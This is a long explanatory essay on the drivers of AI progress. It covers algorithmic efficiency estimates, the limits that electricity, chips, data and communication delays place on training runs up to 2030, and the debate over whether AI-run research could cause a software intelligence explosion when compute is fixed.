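In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) makes a broader case for computing power, based on chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. In each field, researchers tried to build in what people know about the task, which helped only for a while. The breakthrough came from search or learning, two general methods that can use almost any amount of computing. Sutton thinks researchers keep making this mistake because computing power hardly changes during a single project, so their own knowledge seems to be all they can add. Over a slightly longer period, computing becomes vastly cheaper.

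Researchers thought expert knowledge was the slow component, but it turned out to be replaceable. This is probably the best historical evidence that a fast component can make up for a slow one in AI. It also explains why experts may be bad at identifying their field's bottleneck, since they judge by what they are trying to supply.

But Sutton's examples all come from methods that could use more computing, and somebody had to find those methods. He partly concedes this when he writes that computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". The oldest SAT solver in the time leap challenge gained nothing from twenty years of faster hardware. AlexNet also depended on more than hardware and data. Krizhevsky and colleagues thought that even ImageNet was too small to teach a network everything about objects, so the design had to supply some knowledge. Convolution builds in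 the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern is worth detecting wherever it appears in the picture.

### How much the new ideas were worth

Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's creators, gave four reasons why backpropagation had failed to live up to its promise. According to lecture notes from the University of Waterloo, he said that the datasets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, researchers chose the starting weights badly, and they used the wrong kind of unit. The last two reasons are about ideas. The figures in the first two are loose, since in his own lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton said the datasets were only hundreds of times too small and the computers thousands of times too slow.

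In older networks, a unit's output levelled off for large inputs, which left backpropagation with almost no signal. A rectified linear unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so its output keeps rising as the input grows. In one test by Krizhevsky and colleagues, a small network with these units learned six times as fast as one with the older units. They said they could not have experimented with such large networks without them. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, hardware improvements alone would take about four years to give the same speedup.

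Good starting weights mattered less than people once thought. In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh revived interest in deep networks by training one layer at a time to find such weights. Many researchers believed that deep networks could not learn from random starting weights, but AlexNet did, because it had enough data and computing power.

It is harder to say how much some other ideas depended on hardware. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment in which Karpathy kept LeCun's 1989 network at its original size but trained it with modern techniques, which cut its errors by 60%. Nothing about 1989 computers ruled out these techniques, so the missing component was knowledge. But researchers mostly acquired that knowledge later, by experimenting on much faster machines.

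The last ingredient of AlexNet to appear was dropout, which Hinton's group introduced in 2012. Dropout switches off units at random during training to keep the network from memorising its examples. More photographs would have served the same purpose. The last component to arrive is therefore not always the one that delayed the rest, because people may have added it only to make up for a shortage of something else.

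### The transformer

For language, the last component to arrive was more plausibly a new idea, the transformer. The leading language networks before 2017 were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one word at a time and update a running summary. Each step has to wait for the one before it, so an LSTM leaves much of a GPU idle. The transformer uses attention to relate all the words in a passage directly to one another, so a GPU can process the whole passage at once during training. Translation researchers had already added attention to word-by-word networks in 2014, and the Google team that designed the transformer removed the word-by-word part.

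The transformer is thus a new idea that succeeded partly because it suited the hardware, as one would expect from Hooker's argument. It also reduced the computation needed on any hardware, matching a 2014 English-to-French translation system with 61 times less training compute. Whether language models would have been delayed for long without it depends on how much compute it saves in much larger networks, which takes some care to measure.

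### Measuring progress at a fixed result

Researchers could run old chess programs and solvers on new machines, but neural networks need a different approach because training takes the most computing. Researchers usually fix a level of performance and count how much computing each new method needs to reach it. Hernandez and Brown did this for AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They retrained later networks from public code and stopped each one when it matched AlexNet. To calculate the computing used, they multiplied the operations per photograph by the number of photographs and the number of passes through the whole collection.

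| Network | Saving from fewer passes | Saving per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet (2017) | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet (2017) | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 (2018) | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet (2019) | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet used more computing per pass than AlexNet but needed far fewer passes. Seven years after AlexNet, EfficientNet reached the same accuracy with 44 times less computing, so the requirement halved every 16 months. Moore's law gives a factor of 11 over the same period.

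The 44-fold saving is uncertain. If AlexNet's developers had stopped training when it was within half a percent of its final accuracy, the saving would have been 30-fold. Smoothing the training schedule of the later networks often changed their results by a factor of two to four. The method also leaves out AlexNet's own improvement over earlier networks, because none of them had reached its accuracy. Hernandez and Brown think this omission is larger than the other errors and that 44 is probably too low. The solver studies had a similar problem with tasks that the old programs never finished.

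Language models are too expensive to retrain in this way, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used statistics. They started from a scaling law, a formula for how a model's prediction error falls as it grows. A simplified version is

error = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. They then assumed that better methods make each weight and each word of text count for more every year, so that N and D in the formula grow exponentially even if the real numbers stay fixed. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two gains multiply. If each weight and each word became twice as useful every 16.8 months, the compute needed for a given error would halve every 8.4 months.

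Ho and colleagues found that rate by fitting the formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extrapolating it from 2014 to 2023, they estimated a total gain from better algorithms of about 22,000 times. The computing used in training grew about a millionfold over the same years, so compute contributed more than algorithms did. They estimated that the transformer contributed a factor of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7.

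Nobody has observed a gain of 22,000 directly. Newer models tend to have both better methods and more compute, so it is hard to separate the two effects statistically. Ho and colleagues also warned that some innovations might help large models much more than small ones, whereas their main formula gives every model the same benefit.

### Testing the innovations one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tested that warning in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small transformers, undid one modern improvement at a time and measured how much extra compute the model then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped, so a model with all the improvements, including the switch from an LSTM, reduced compute by a factor of only 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the individual savings. Even with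 generous allowances for better data and other changes they could not test, the total reduction at small scale stayed below a factor of 100.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. Most later refinements, by contrast, saved about the same fraction at every size they tried. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these trends to the typical large training run of 2023, about 10²² FLOP:

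| Change | Saving in compute at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and training text | 3.7 times |
| All the other innovations together | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The second row corrects a mistake in how developers split a fixed budget between a bigger model and more text. OpenAI researchers published a rule in 2020 that favoured bigger models, but DeepMind researchers showed in 2022 that the two should grow in equal proportion. The mistake matters little for a small model but a lot for a large one. Together the first two rows account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, tiny by current standards, all the algorithmic progress since 2012 might be worth only a factor of 20, less than Moore's law gives in a decade.

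If this is right, most of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of discoveries came from two discoveries and a steadily growing budget. Gundlach and colleagues show how misleading the usual measure can be. If developers keep training the same kind of transformer on ever more compute, its efficiency appears to improve by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but doesn't improve at all when compared with an ordinary transformer.

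The 2023 figures extrapolate the trend by a factor of at least 100,000, since the largest models in these experiments had 29 million weights and the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930 instead of 3,360, which suggests that the result is sensitive to small differences in slope. Developers have also spent years learning to train large transformers, while hardly anyone has tried to scale up LSTMs. Part of the measured gap could reflect that neglect, which would fit Hooker's argument.

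Training compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, which gives a rough way to convert the estimates into delays. If the transformer was worth a factor of 7.2, developers without it would have fallen less than a year and a half behind. If it was worth a factor of 352, the delay by 2023 would have been about four years and still growing. The transformer was therefore a soft bottleneck that became harder to work around as models grew.

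### Better data and the estimates of 2026

Measurements of the compute needed to reach a fixed result usually count better training text as an algorithmic improvement. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated the effect of the text from that of the recipe for building the model. They chose a public recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 compared with the oldest, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15, well below the 44 expected if the two savings multiplied.

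The improvement in text came mainly from larger collections and better filtering. The 2019 collection contained web pages recommended on the forum Reddit, while the 2025 one drew on the whole web and used a trained program to select useful pages. Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models hardly mattered. Much of it was meant to keep very large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory, problems that don't arise in runs as small as theirs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) likewise lists innovations that made long texts practical instead of reducing the computation needed for short ones. Filtering, however, may matter less in large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well.

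Estimates of the overall rate now differ enormously.

| What the estimate covers | Period | Yearly fall in compute for the same result |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's accuracy on photographs | 2012–2019 | 1.7 times |
| Language models, statistical fit | 2012–2023 | 2.7 times |
| Language models, separate innovations scaled up | 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |
| Public recipes and text, small runs | 2019–2025 | 1.6 times |
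| All training, including the stages after a model learns from text | best guess in 2026 | 10 times (2 to 50) |
| Catching up with earlier models | 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |

The best guess for all training is from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, and its interval is meant to have an 80% chance of containing the true value. Ho also accepts a serious criticism of the 2024 study, that it assumed every developer had equally good methods at any given time. Without that assumption, the rate could be up to nine times slower. The last row comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracks the model that reaches each level of ability with the least training compute. Catching up can be much easier than leading, because a developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one and leave the larger one's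 compute out of the count. The rows measure different things, so the table doesn't show that progress has accelerated.

### Compute as a source of algorithms

Developers need compute to find better algorithms as well as to benefit from them. Later researchers traced the mistaken rule of 2020, for example, partly to the small size of the models in the original experiments, and a study that trained larger ones corrected it. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method could also make small models worse and large ones better, so a researcher with a small budget would discard it.

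Cheaper computing makes better algorithms arrive sooner, which undermines an assumption behind most versions of the bottleneck argument, that hardware and software each improve at their own speed. Lanier was right in 2000 that much software had improved slowly, but he was observing a time when researchers could afford few large experiments. Extrapolating from that rate would have predicted too little progress, because faster hardware was about to speed up improvements in software.

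The same dependence makes progress more fragile. If algorithms improved independently, they would keep improving through a shortage of chips or money. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, innovations that work equally well at any scale contributed a factor of only 2.6 in eleven years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) converts this to about 9% a year and notes that it is far below other estimates. A forecaster who expected algorithms to keep improving two- or threefold a year after compute stalled could be badly wrong.

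Progress can stall even while chips keep improving. Thompson and colleagues compared AlexNet with a 2018 network that made half as many errors and used over 1,000 times as much computing. Better hardware accounted for only a factor of six. The rest came from using more processors for longer, which costs money. So the fast component of the 2010s was largely spending, which can stop growing much more abruptly than chips stop improving.

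Forecasters can also be too optimistic. The transformer's lead over the LSTM grows as developers train larger models, and the usual measure counts that growth as algorithmic progress. But the transformer's scaling law already includes the benefit of the extra compute, so forecasters who add a historical rate of algorithmic progress to a forecast based on that law may count the same improvement twice.

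Still, 9% a year probably underestimates what would survive a stall. If training budgets had stopped growing in 2017, the field would still have had the transformer, which Gundlach and colleagues credit with a gain of about 77-fold at that year's scale. A stall would have prevented that gain from growing to its much larger 2023 size. It would also have made the next such idea harder to find, but nobody knows by how much.

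*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise a system's abilities only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. Beyond that point, compute is a hard bottleneck, and further ideas don't help until it grows. The paper also offers a more hopeful reading of the evidence. Developers may have found algorithms that favour large scale because they expected their budgets to keep growing and looked for methods that suited larger budgets. With fixed budgets, they would have had a reason to look for other kinds of algorithms.

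The historical data can't show which of these readings is right, because compute grew throughout the period. Recent experience gives the second some support. Epoch AI observed in early 2026 that abilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely explanation. Ilya Sutskever, another of AlexNet's creators, also expects ideas to matter more again. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling until 2025 and a new age of research from 2026. But even the first age of research began with AlexNet, whose creators wrote that they could improve their results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

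## Electricity, chips, data and delay as limits on AI training

Training larger models takes more chips, memory, buildings, electricity and data. When Epoch AI published *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* in August 2024, the largest training runs were growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI considered four possible limits on this growth (power, chip production, training data and communication delays) and estimated the largest run that each would allow by 2030.

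### Four ceilings

The power calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, and scales it up to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the size that the trend would reach by 2030:

1. Meta used 16,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. Each needed 1,700 watts, including cooling and networking, so the run needed 27 megawatts.
2. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times as large.
3. By then chips would be four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic would double the gain, and the run would last three times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24.
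4. The 2030 run would therefore need about 200 times as much power as Meta's, or roughly 6 gigawatts (GW).

US data centres drew about 20 GW on average in 2024. Epoch AI expected their capacity, which exceeds their average use, to grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, with 60 GW going to ordinary uses such as websites and cloud storage. If the leading AI company had a third of the remaining 30 GW and put 80% of its share into one training run, that run would have about 8 GW, spread over several regions.

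In 2024, chip production was limited by shortages of high-bandwidth memory and of advanced packaging, which joins the memory and the processor into one unit. Silicon etching was not the constraint, since two million H100s would take up only about 5% of the relevant production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes NVIDIA's chips. Epoch AI expected output to grow by 30–100% a year. In its middle estimate, one developer would have computing power equal to 100 million H100s, enough for a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

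Text would have been the tightest limit if developers had nothing else to train on. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 25 trillion parameters, using about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP (6 × 25 trillion × 500 trillion). Epoch AI thought images, video and audio could plausibly triple the data. This would raise the compute limit about ninefold, because the model could also have three times as many parameters.

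The fourth limit is delay, because some of the work in training has to happen in sequence. A network computes its layers one after another, and its chips must exchange results as it does so. Training also has to finish one batch of data before starting the next, and beyond a certain size, larger batches help very little. Adding chips does not shorten this sequence, so a run that has to finish within nine months has a maximum size.

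| Limit | Supply available to one run in 2030 | Largest run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1–5 GW at one campus, 2–45 GW over several | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | equal to 20–400 million H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delay | up to nine months of training | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The forecast equals the lowest of the limits, just as a route that needs several components is finished only when the last one is ready. Epoch AI expected power to be the first limit reached, followed by chips. The middle of the power range on a logarithmic scale is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The model also includes alternative routes, since a developer can use one large campus or link several, whichever supports the bigger run. In the model, power and chip supplies tend to grow together because the same investment boom pays for both.

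A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. Six more years of fourfold annual growth from the largest runs of 2024 would reach that size, so Epoch AI was forecasting that the trend could continue to 2030 without a slowdown. The forecast is less precise than it looks, because the range for the power limit alone spans a factor of 100, or more than three years of growth at that pace.

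### Training runs and sites since 2024

In July 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was Grok 4's, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI had released Grok 4 in mid-2025, when the 2024 trend implied less than half that much compute. By July 2026 the trend had reached about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly above the largest known run. But developers publish little about their training, so there may well have been larger runs.

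Single sites have grown quickly. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site could complete that many runs each month. Lee expected Colossus 2 in Tennessee to more than double the number by the end of 2026, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to pass 225 a month by the end of 2027. Nine months at Fairwater's rate would give about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, already within the range Epoch AI had estimated for a single campus in 2030. At the efficiency Epoch AI projected for 2027, such a site would draw roughly 3 GW.

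According to *Largest AI Data Center*, the computing capacity of the largest site doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3-fold a year. Total capacity grew more slowly, 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Training runs can keep growing fourfold a year only if developers make up the difference, for example by training for longer, using less precise arithmetic or combining several sites.

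The existing stock of chips leaves a lot of room for larger training runs. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s by the end of 2025. If all of these chips worked at the rate Meta's did, they could complete the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run forecast for 2030 in less than ten months. Training Grok 4 took about 0.2% of the computation they could do in a year. But the chips are spread across many companies and sites, and their owners also need them to serve customers and run experiments.

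### Which limit was tightest

In 2023 the main constraint on the supply of AI chips was packaging. That December, TSMC could package about 15,000 wafers a month for AI chips, and it planned to more than double this within a year. High-bandwidth memory was also scarce, and manufacturers increased production partly by switching capacity from ordinary memory.

By 2026 the supply of electricity and memory had become harder to expand. That spring, the International Energy Agency (IEA) reported in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory had developed over the previous six months and would probably last until at least the end of 2027. Bottlenecks in energy equipment had also worsened.

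The agency's World Energy Outlook, published in November, projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the agency says slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are limiting growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can now support.

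The tightest limit therefore seems to have changed within about three years, though packaging has remained a limit throughout. IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) includes it among six current bottlenecks, along with memory, gas turbines, electrical transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines. Companies can also face different limits at the same time, since one may lack power for its chips while another has power but no chips.

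On Rosenberg's account of bottlenecks, we should expect several shortages at once, because companies work on the tightest one until others are about as tight. Further expansion then becomes harder, because easing one shortage allows little growth before another limits it.

### What money and substitutes achieved

The largest technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expected them to spend 75% more in 2026. Yet in spring the IEA projected that data centres would use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, close to its projection from a year earlier. The November figure is only slightly higher. By the IEA's reckoning, most of the extra money could not buy more electricity before 2030.

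Some developers have responded by building gas-fired power stations next to their data centres. At Epoch AI's 2024 prices, a gas plant without carbon capture costs about $900 per kilowatt, while the chips that use the power cost about $17,000 per kilowatt. Developers can easily afford the plants, but they have trouble getting the turbines, for which orders rose 70% in 2025. They also have to build 30–70% extra generating capacity, because the supply must be reliable and an AI data centre's demand can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* identifies batteries as a way to absorb these swings.

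The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15–27 GW by 2030, mostly in the United States, which would be a substantial addition to the power available for AI. But satellite images showed land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of the US projects. On-site gas reduces the need for scarce grid connections, but turbines are also scarce, and the agency doubts that this route is necessarily faster than waiting for the grid.

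Other chip designs help in a similarly limited way. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, with the American company Broadcom. Broadcom's shipments of TPU computing power doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. TPUs make Google and its customers less dependent on NVIDIA, but they also need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, so they compete for the same scarce parts. Huawei's chips give China a separate supply, though the company's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

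Developers have had more success easing the shortage of text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Developers can also keep the best attempts as synthetic data, meaning training examples produced by a model. Both methods work well in mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. They help less where no one can check answers reliably.

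Epoch AI considered synthetic data in 2024 but left it out of its estimates because the evidence was mixed. It guessed that producing the data for a new model would take about as much computing as training the model. It can take far more. For AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without human games, DeepMind used roughly 100 times as much computing to simulate games as to train the network. Synthetic data can therefore ease a shortage of data, but producing it increases the demand for chips and power.

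Models can also use more computing when they answer a question. Epoch AI's earlier research found that step-by-step reasoning, at ten times the computing per answer, improved results about as much as ten times the training compute. A developer without a large enough site for a bigger training run can therefore get some of the same benefit by using more computing per answer, and can spread that work over any number of sites. But each answer then takes more energy, and the IEA finds that reasoning and agentic tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much as a simple text query. These tasks also generate a lot of text, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth, so using more computing per answer probably contributed to the memory shortage.

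### Training over several sites

Developers could spread the 2030 run's 6 GW across several sites if they can link them. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the November outlook counts 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 GW. They average a little over half a gigawatt each, so the run would need about eleven sites of average size.

When training is split across data centres, each site can process part of a batch, and then the sites combine their corrections to the model's weights. Epoch AI estimated how much distance would slow this down on a hypothetical 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre connecting data centres across the United States. Signals would take 0.11 seconds to go round the loop twice for each update. That would still allow 240 million updates in 300 days, enough for a run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

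The amount of data to send is a bigger problem. Sending the corrections for a model with 16 trillion weights through a single network switch of the kind available in 2024 would take about five seconds per update, which would cap the training run at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But developers can install more switches and fibre, which cost little compared with the chips. With the connections Epoch AI expected by 2030, the cap would rise to between 3 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Google has reportedly already trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, though how far apart they were is unclear.

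### Delays that money shortens little

Some supplies can grow within a year or two, while others take most of a decade. The table gives the times from Epoch AI's 2024 study.

| What developers need | Typical time |
|---|---|
| More packaging capacity | planned to more than double in one year |
| A natural gas or solar plant | under 2 years to build |
| A large transformer | up to 2 years for delivery |
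| A power station of over 3 GW | about 5 years |
| A US grid connection for a new power plant | about 5 years in the queue |
| A transmission line | about 10 years |

Money has less effect on the limits towards the bottom of the table. A company can pay a factory to work extra shifts, but a transmission line crosses many people's land and needs approval from several authorities. Local opposition to data centres, over their effect on electricity prices and the environment, adds to the delays.

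Spending more on chip factories increases their capacity, but capacity grows more slowly than spending. From 2014 to 2023, TSMC's capital spending grew by about 15% a year, while the number of wafers it could process grew by 8%. From this relationship, Epoch AI estimated that 50% annual growth in spending would raise annual capacity growth to about 27%. The gap arises because a large part of the spending goes into harder manufacturing processes and more expensive machines instead of additional wafers.

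Governments could shorten some of the waits by changing the rules. Worldwide, over 2,500 GW of power plants, storage projects and large electricity users are waiting to connect to the grid. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that better use of existing lines and more flexible connection rules could let up to 1,600 GW of these projects connect in the near term. For instance, a data centre might connect sooner by agreeing to use less power when demand is high. The obstacle is therefore partly legal, as it was for London's early electrical utilities.

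### Whether growth will slow around 2030

People who expect a slowdown can point out that the computation used in training runs has been growing fourfold or fivefold a year, much faster than the electricity used by AI-focused data centres. Those data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, but the IEA expects their use only to triple by 2030, which is about 25% a year. Chips have been improving, but not nearly fast enough to close the gap.

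This need not stop the largest run before 2030, because a single run uses a small share of total computing capacity. If AI data centres use three times as much electricity in 2030 and chips become 28% more efficient each year, as Epoch AI assumed, total capacity will grow about tenfold. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would then take roughly 8% of a year's worldwide capacity. If efficiency instead improves by 70% a year, which is closer to what recent growth in capacity and electricity use suggests, the run would take about 2%. Epoch AI thought the leading developer could put about a quarter of the available supply into one run. Customers would therefore feel a general shortage first, through higher prices and tighter limits on use, unless developers chose to give up the larger runs.

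They might choose to, because a run of that size would need hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips. The IEA notes that technology companies can no longer finance data centres from their own resources alone, which makes further growth depend on investors' confidence. Cloud companies must also remain willing to take the risk, since they own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 update that again found growth to 2030 feasible, lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a slowdown, along with regulation and shortages of chips or energy.

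The opposite view is that developers have overcome every limit named so far. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity, reinforcement learning supplemented scarce text, and the largest sites kept growing despite crowded grids. This record is a good reason to doubt claims that the current shortage is permanent, but it covers only three years, which is too short to test a limit that takes ten years to remove.

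The early limits were also easier to get past because AI was a small customer at the start of that period. Its data centres had about 8% of North American capacity at the end of 2023, and its chips needed only a small part of TSMC's output. Developers could grow by outbidding other users. Memory manufacturers could supply more to AI by moving production away from ordinary memory, but each factory can make that switch only once. As AI takes a larger share, further growth depends more on new factories and power plants, so the limits become harder to get past.

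Longer training runs can offset some of the shortage. A run that lasts twice as long needs half as many chips and half the power. Developers normally avoid very long runs because a competitor who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. If progress slows, starting later brings less of an advantage, so long runs make more sense. Epoch AI allowed for this in its model but did not expect any run to last more than a year.

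The timing of a slowdown is harder to predict than it looks from the supply figures. The IEA expects shortages to hold back growth in the next few years, but thinks growth could speed up after 2030, once investments in chip factories and energy equipment have taken effect. A power station ordered during the 2025 boom would open in about 2030 if it took five years to build. On that schedule, supply for AI training would be tightest before 2030 and would start to catch up at about the time many people expect the limits to start constraining training.

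## AI research done by AI when compute is fixed

If shortages of chips and power slow the growth of compute before 2030, AI companies can still try to find better methods that get more out of the chips they have. Until recently, people had to do this work, but AI systems now do a growing share of it. Some forecasters expect a feedback loop in which AI improves its own software, becomes a better researcher and improves the software again, faster each time, on the same hardware. They call this a software intelligence explosion.

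The bottleneck argument is one of the strongest objections to this forecast. Machine learning research relies on experiments, which use compute. If a company had a million AI researchers but no extra chips, most of them would be waiting to run experiments. They could design each experiment more carefully, but only up to a point. Researchers also tend to find the easy ideas first, so each new idea takes more experiments than the last. Compute would therefore set the pace, however abundant thinking became. Whether this is right depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments, which the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures.

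### The ceiling on the speed of research

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's 2025 note on compute bottlenecks, states the objection with a formula that economists use for the output of an economy, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of software progress, K is the compute available for research and L is the amount of research labour, human or artificial. All three equal 1 today. ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other, and σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

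Now keep compute at 1 and let labour grow without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and only the compute term remains, so

maximum speed = (½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ)

If ρ is −1, research can never go more than twice as fast as today, no matter how many AI researchers are added or how clever they are. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, which economists call the Cobb–Douglas function. Speed then has no ceiling, but a hundred times the labour gives only ten times the speed. The table shows the speed for different amounts of labour, with compute fixed.

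| σ | ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 | about 6 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |

A modest increase in σ, from 0.71 to 0.91, raises the ceiling from about 6 to about 1,000. But with ten times the labour, every row of the table except the top one lies between 2.4 and 3.2. Measurements made while AI labour is still limited will therefore be of little use for estimating the ceiling.

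Epoch AI had based its version of the argument on a 2014 study by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, which estimated that σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. At that value, Epoch AI argued, a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved even tenfold. Davidson was unsure how Epoch AI had reached the tenfold figure. In Davidson's reconstruction, research could never go more than six times as fast as today, and it would slow down again as ideas became harder to find. Other economic estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling on research speed between about 2 and 100 times today's.

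Epoch AI acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate for AI research itself. It used an estimate from manufacturing instead, reasoning that inputs complement each other to some extent in most of the economy, and probably in AI research too.

### Why factories may be a poor guide

Davidson thinks the manufacturing figure is too low for AI research, partly because the estimates measure what happens when a factory gets more workers. An AI company would also get smarter and faster ones, and intelligence matters more in research than on a production line. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times, slightly above the ceiling at σ = 0.71. If they are right, a company staffed with the best human researchers could speed up progress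 more than Epoch AI's figure allows even for superhuman ones. Eight guesses are weak evidence, though, and the respondents work in a field where exceptional talent is highly valued.

Economists also tend to estimate a higher σ over longer periods. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that a sudden increase in workers is of little use at first because there aren't enough machines, but that firms later invent production methods that make better use of the workers. Human organisations need years to do this, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. That seems optimistic if finding a better arrangement requires experiments.

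Economists usually estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would raise that ratio by several orders of magnitude. No one has tested the formula over such a range, which is equal reason to distrust a ceiling of 6 and a ceiling of 1,000.

Davidson puts more weight on what the low ceilings would imply. He finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers could speed up today's software progress less than tenfold, and he also thinks a limit below thirtyfold is unlikely. They could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, choose far better ideas to test and optimise every piece of code. A washing machine factory has few such opportunities. Working backwards from these judgements, he concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He admits that a sceptic could accept a low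 maximum speed, and this part of the argument depends on competing intuitions about what such researchers could do.

His last reply resembles the distinction between routes and components. The CES formula treats research as a single process limited by its weakest component. But there may be several routes to better AI, such as extrapolating from small experiments, building better tools around an existing model, or using a model to produce better training data. The objection works only if compute holds back all of them. Patel and Han found that better text saved more compute than better model recipes, which gives some support to the idea that there are several routes, though producing and testing that text also takes compute.

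Davidson, who wrote the best-known reply to the bottleneck argument, still gave a 10–40% chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defined an explosion as software improvements equivalent to at least 100,000 times as much training compute, achieved within a year and without more hardware.

### What counts as an experiment

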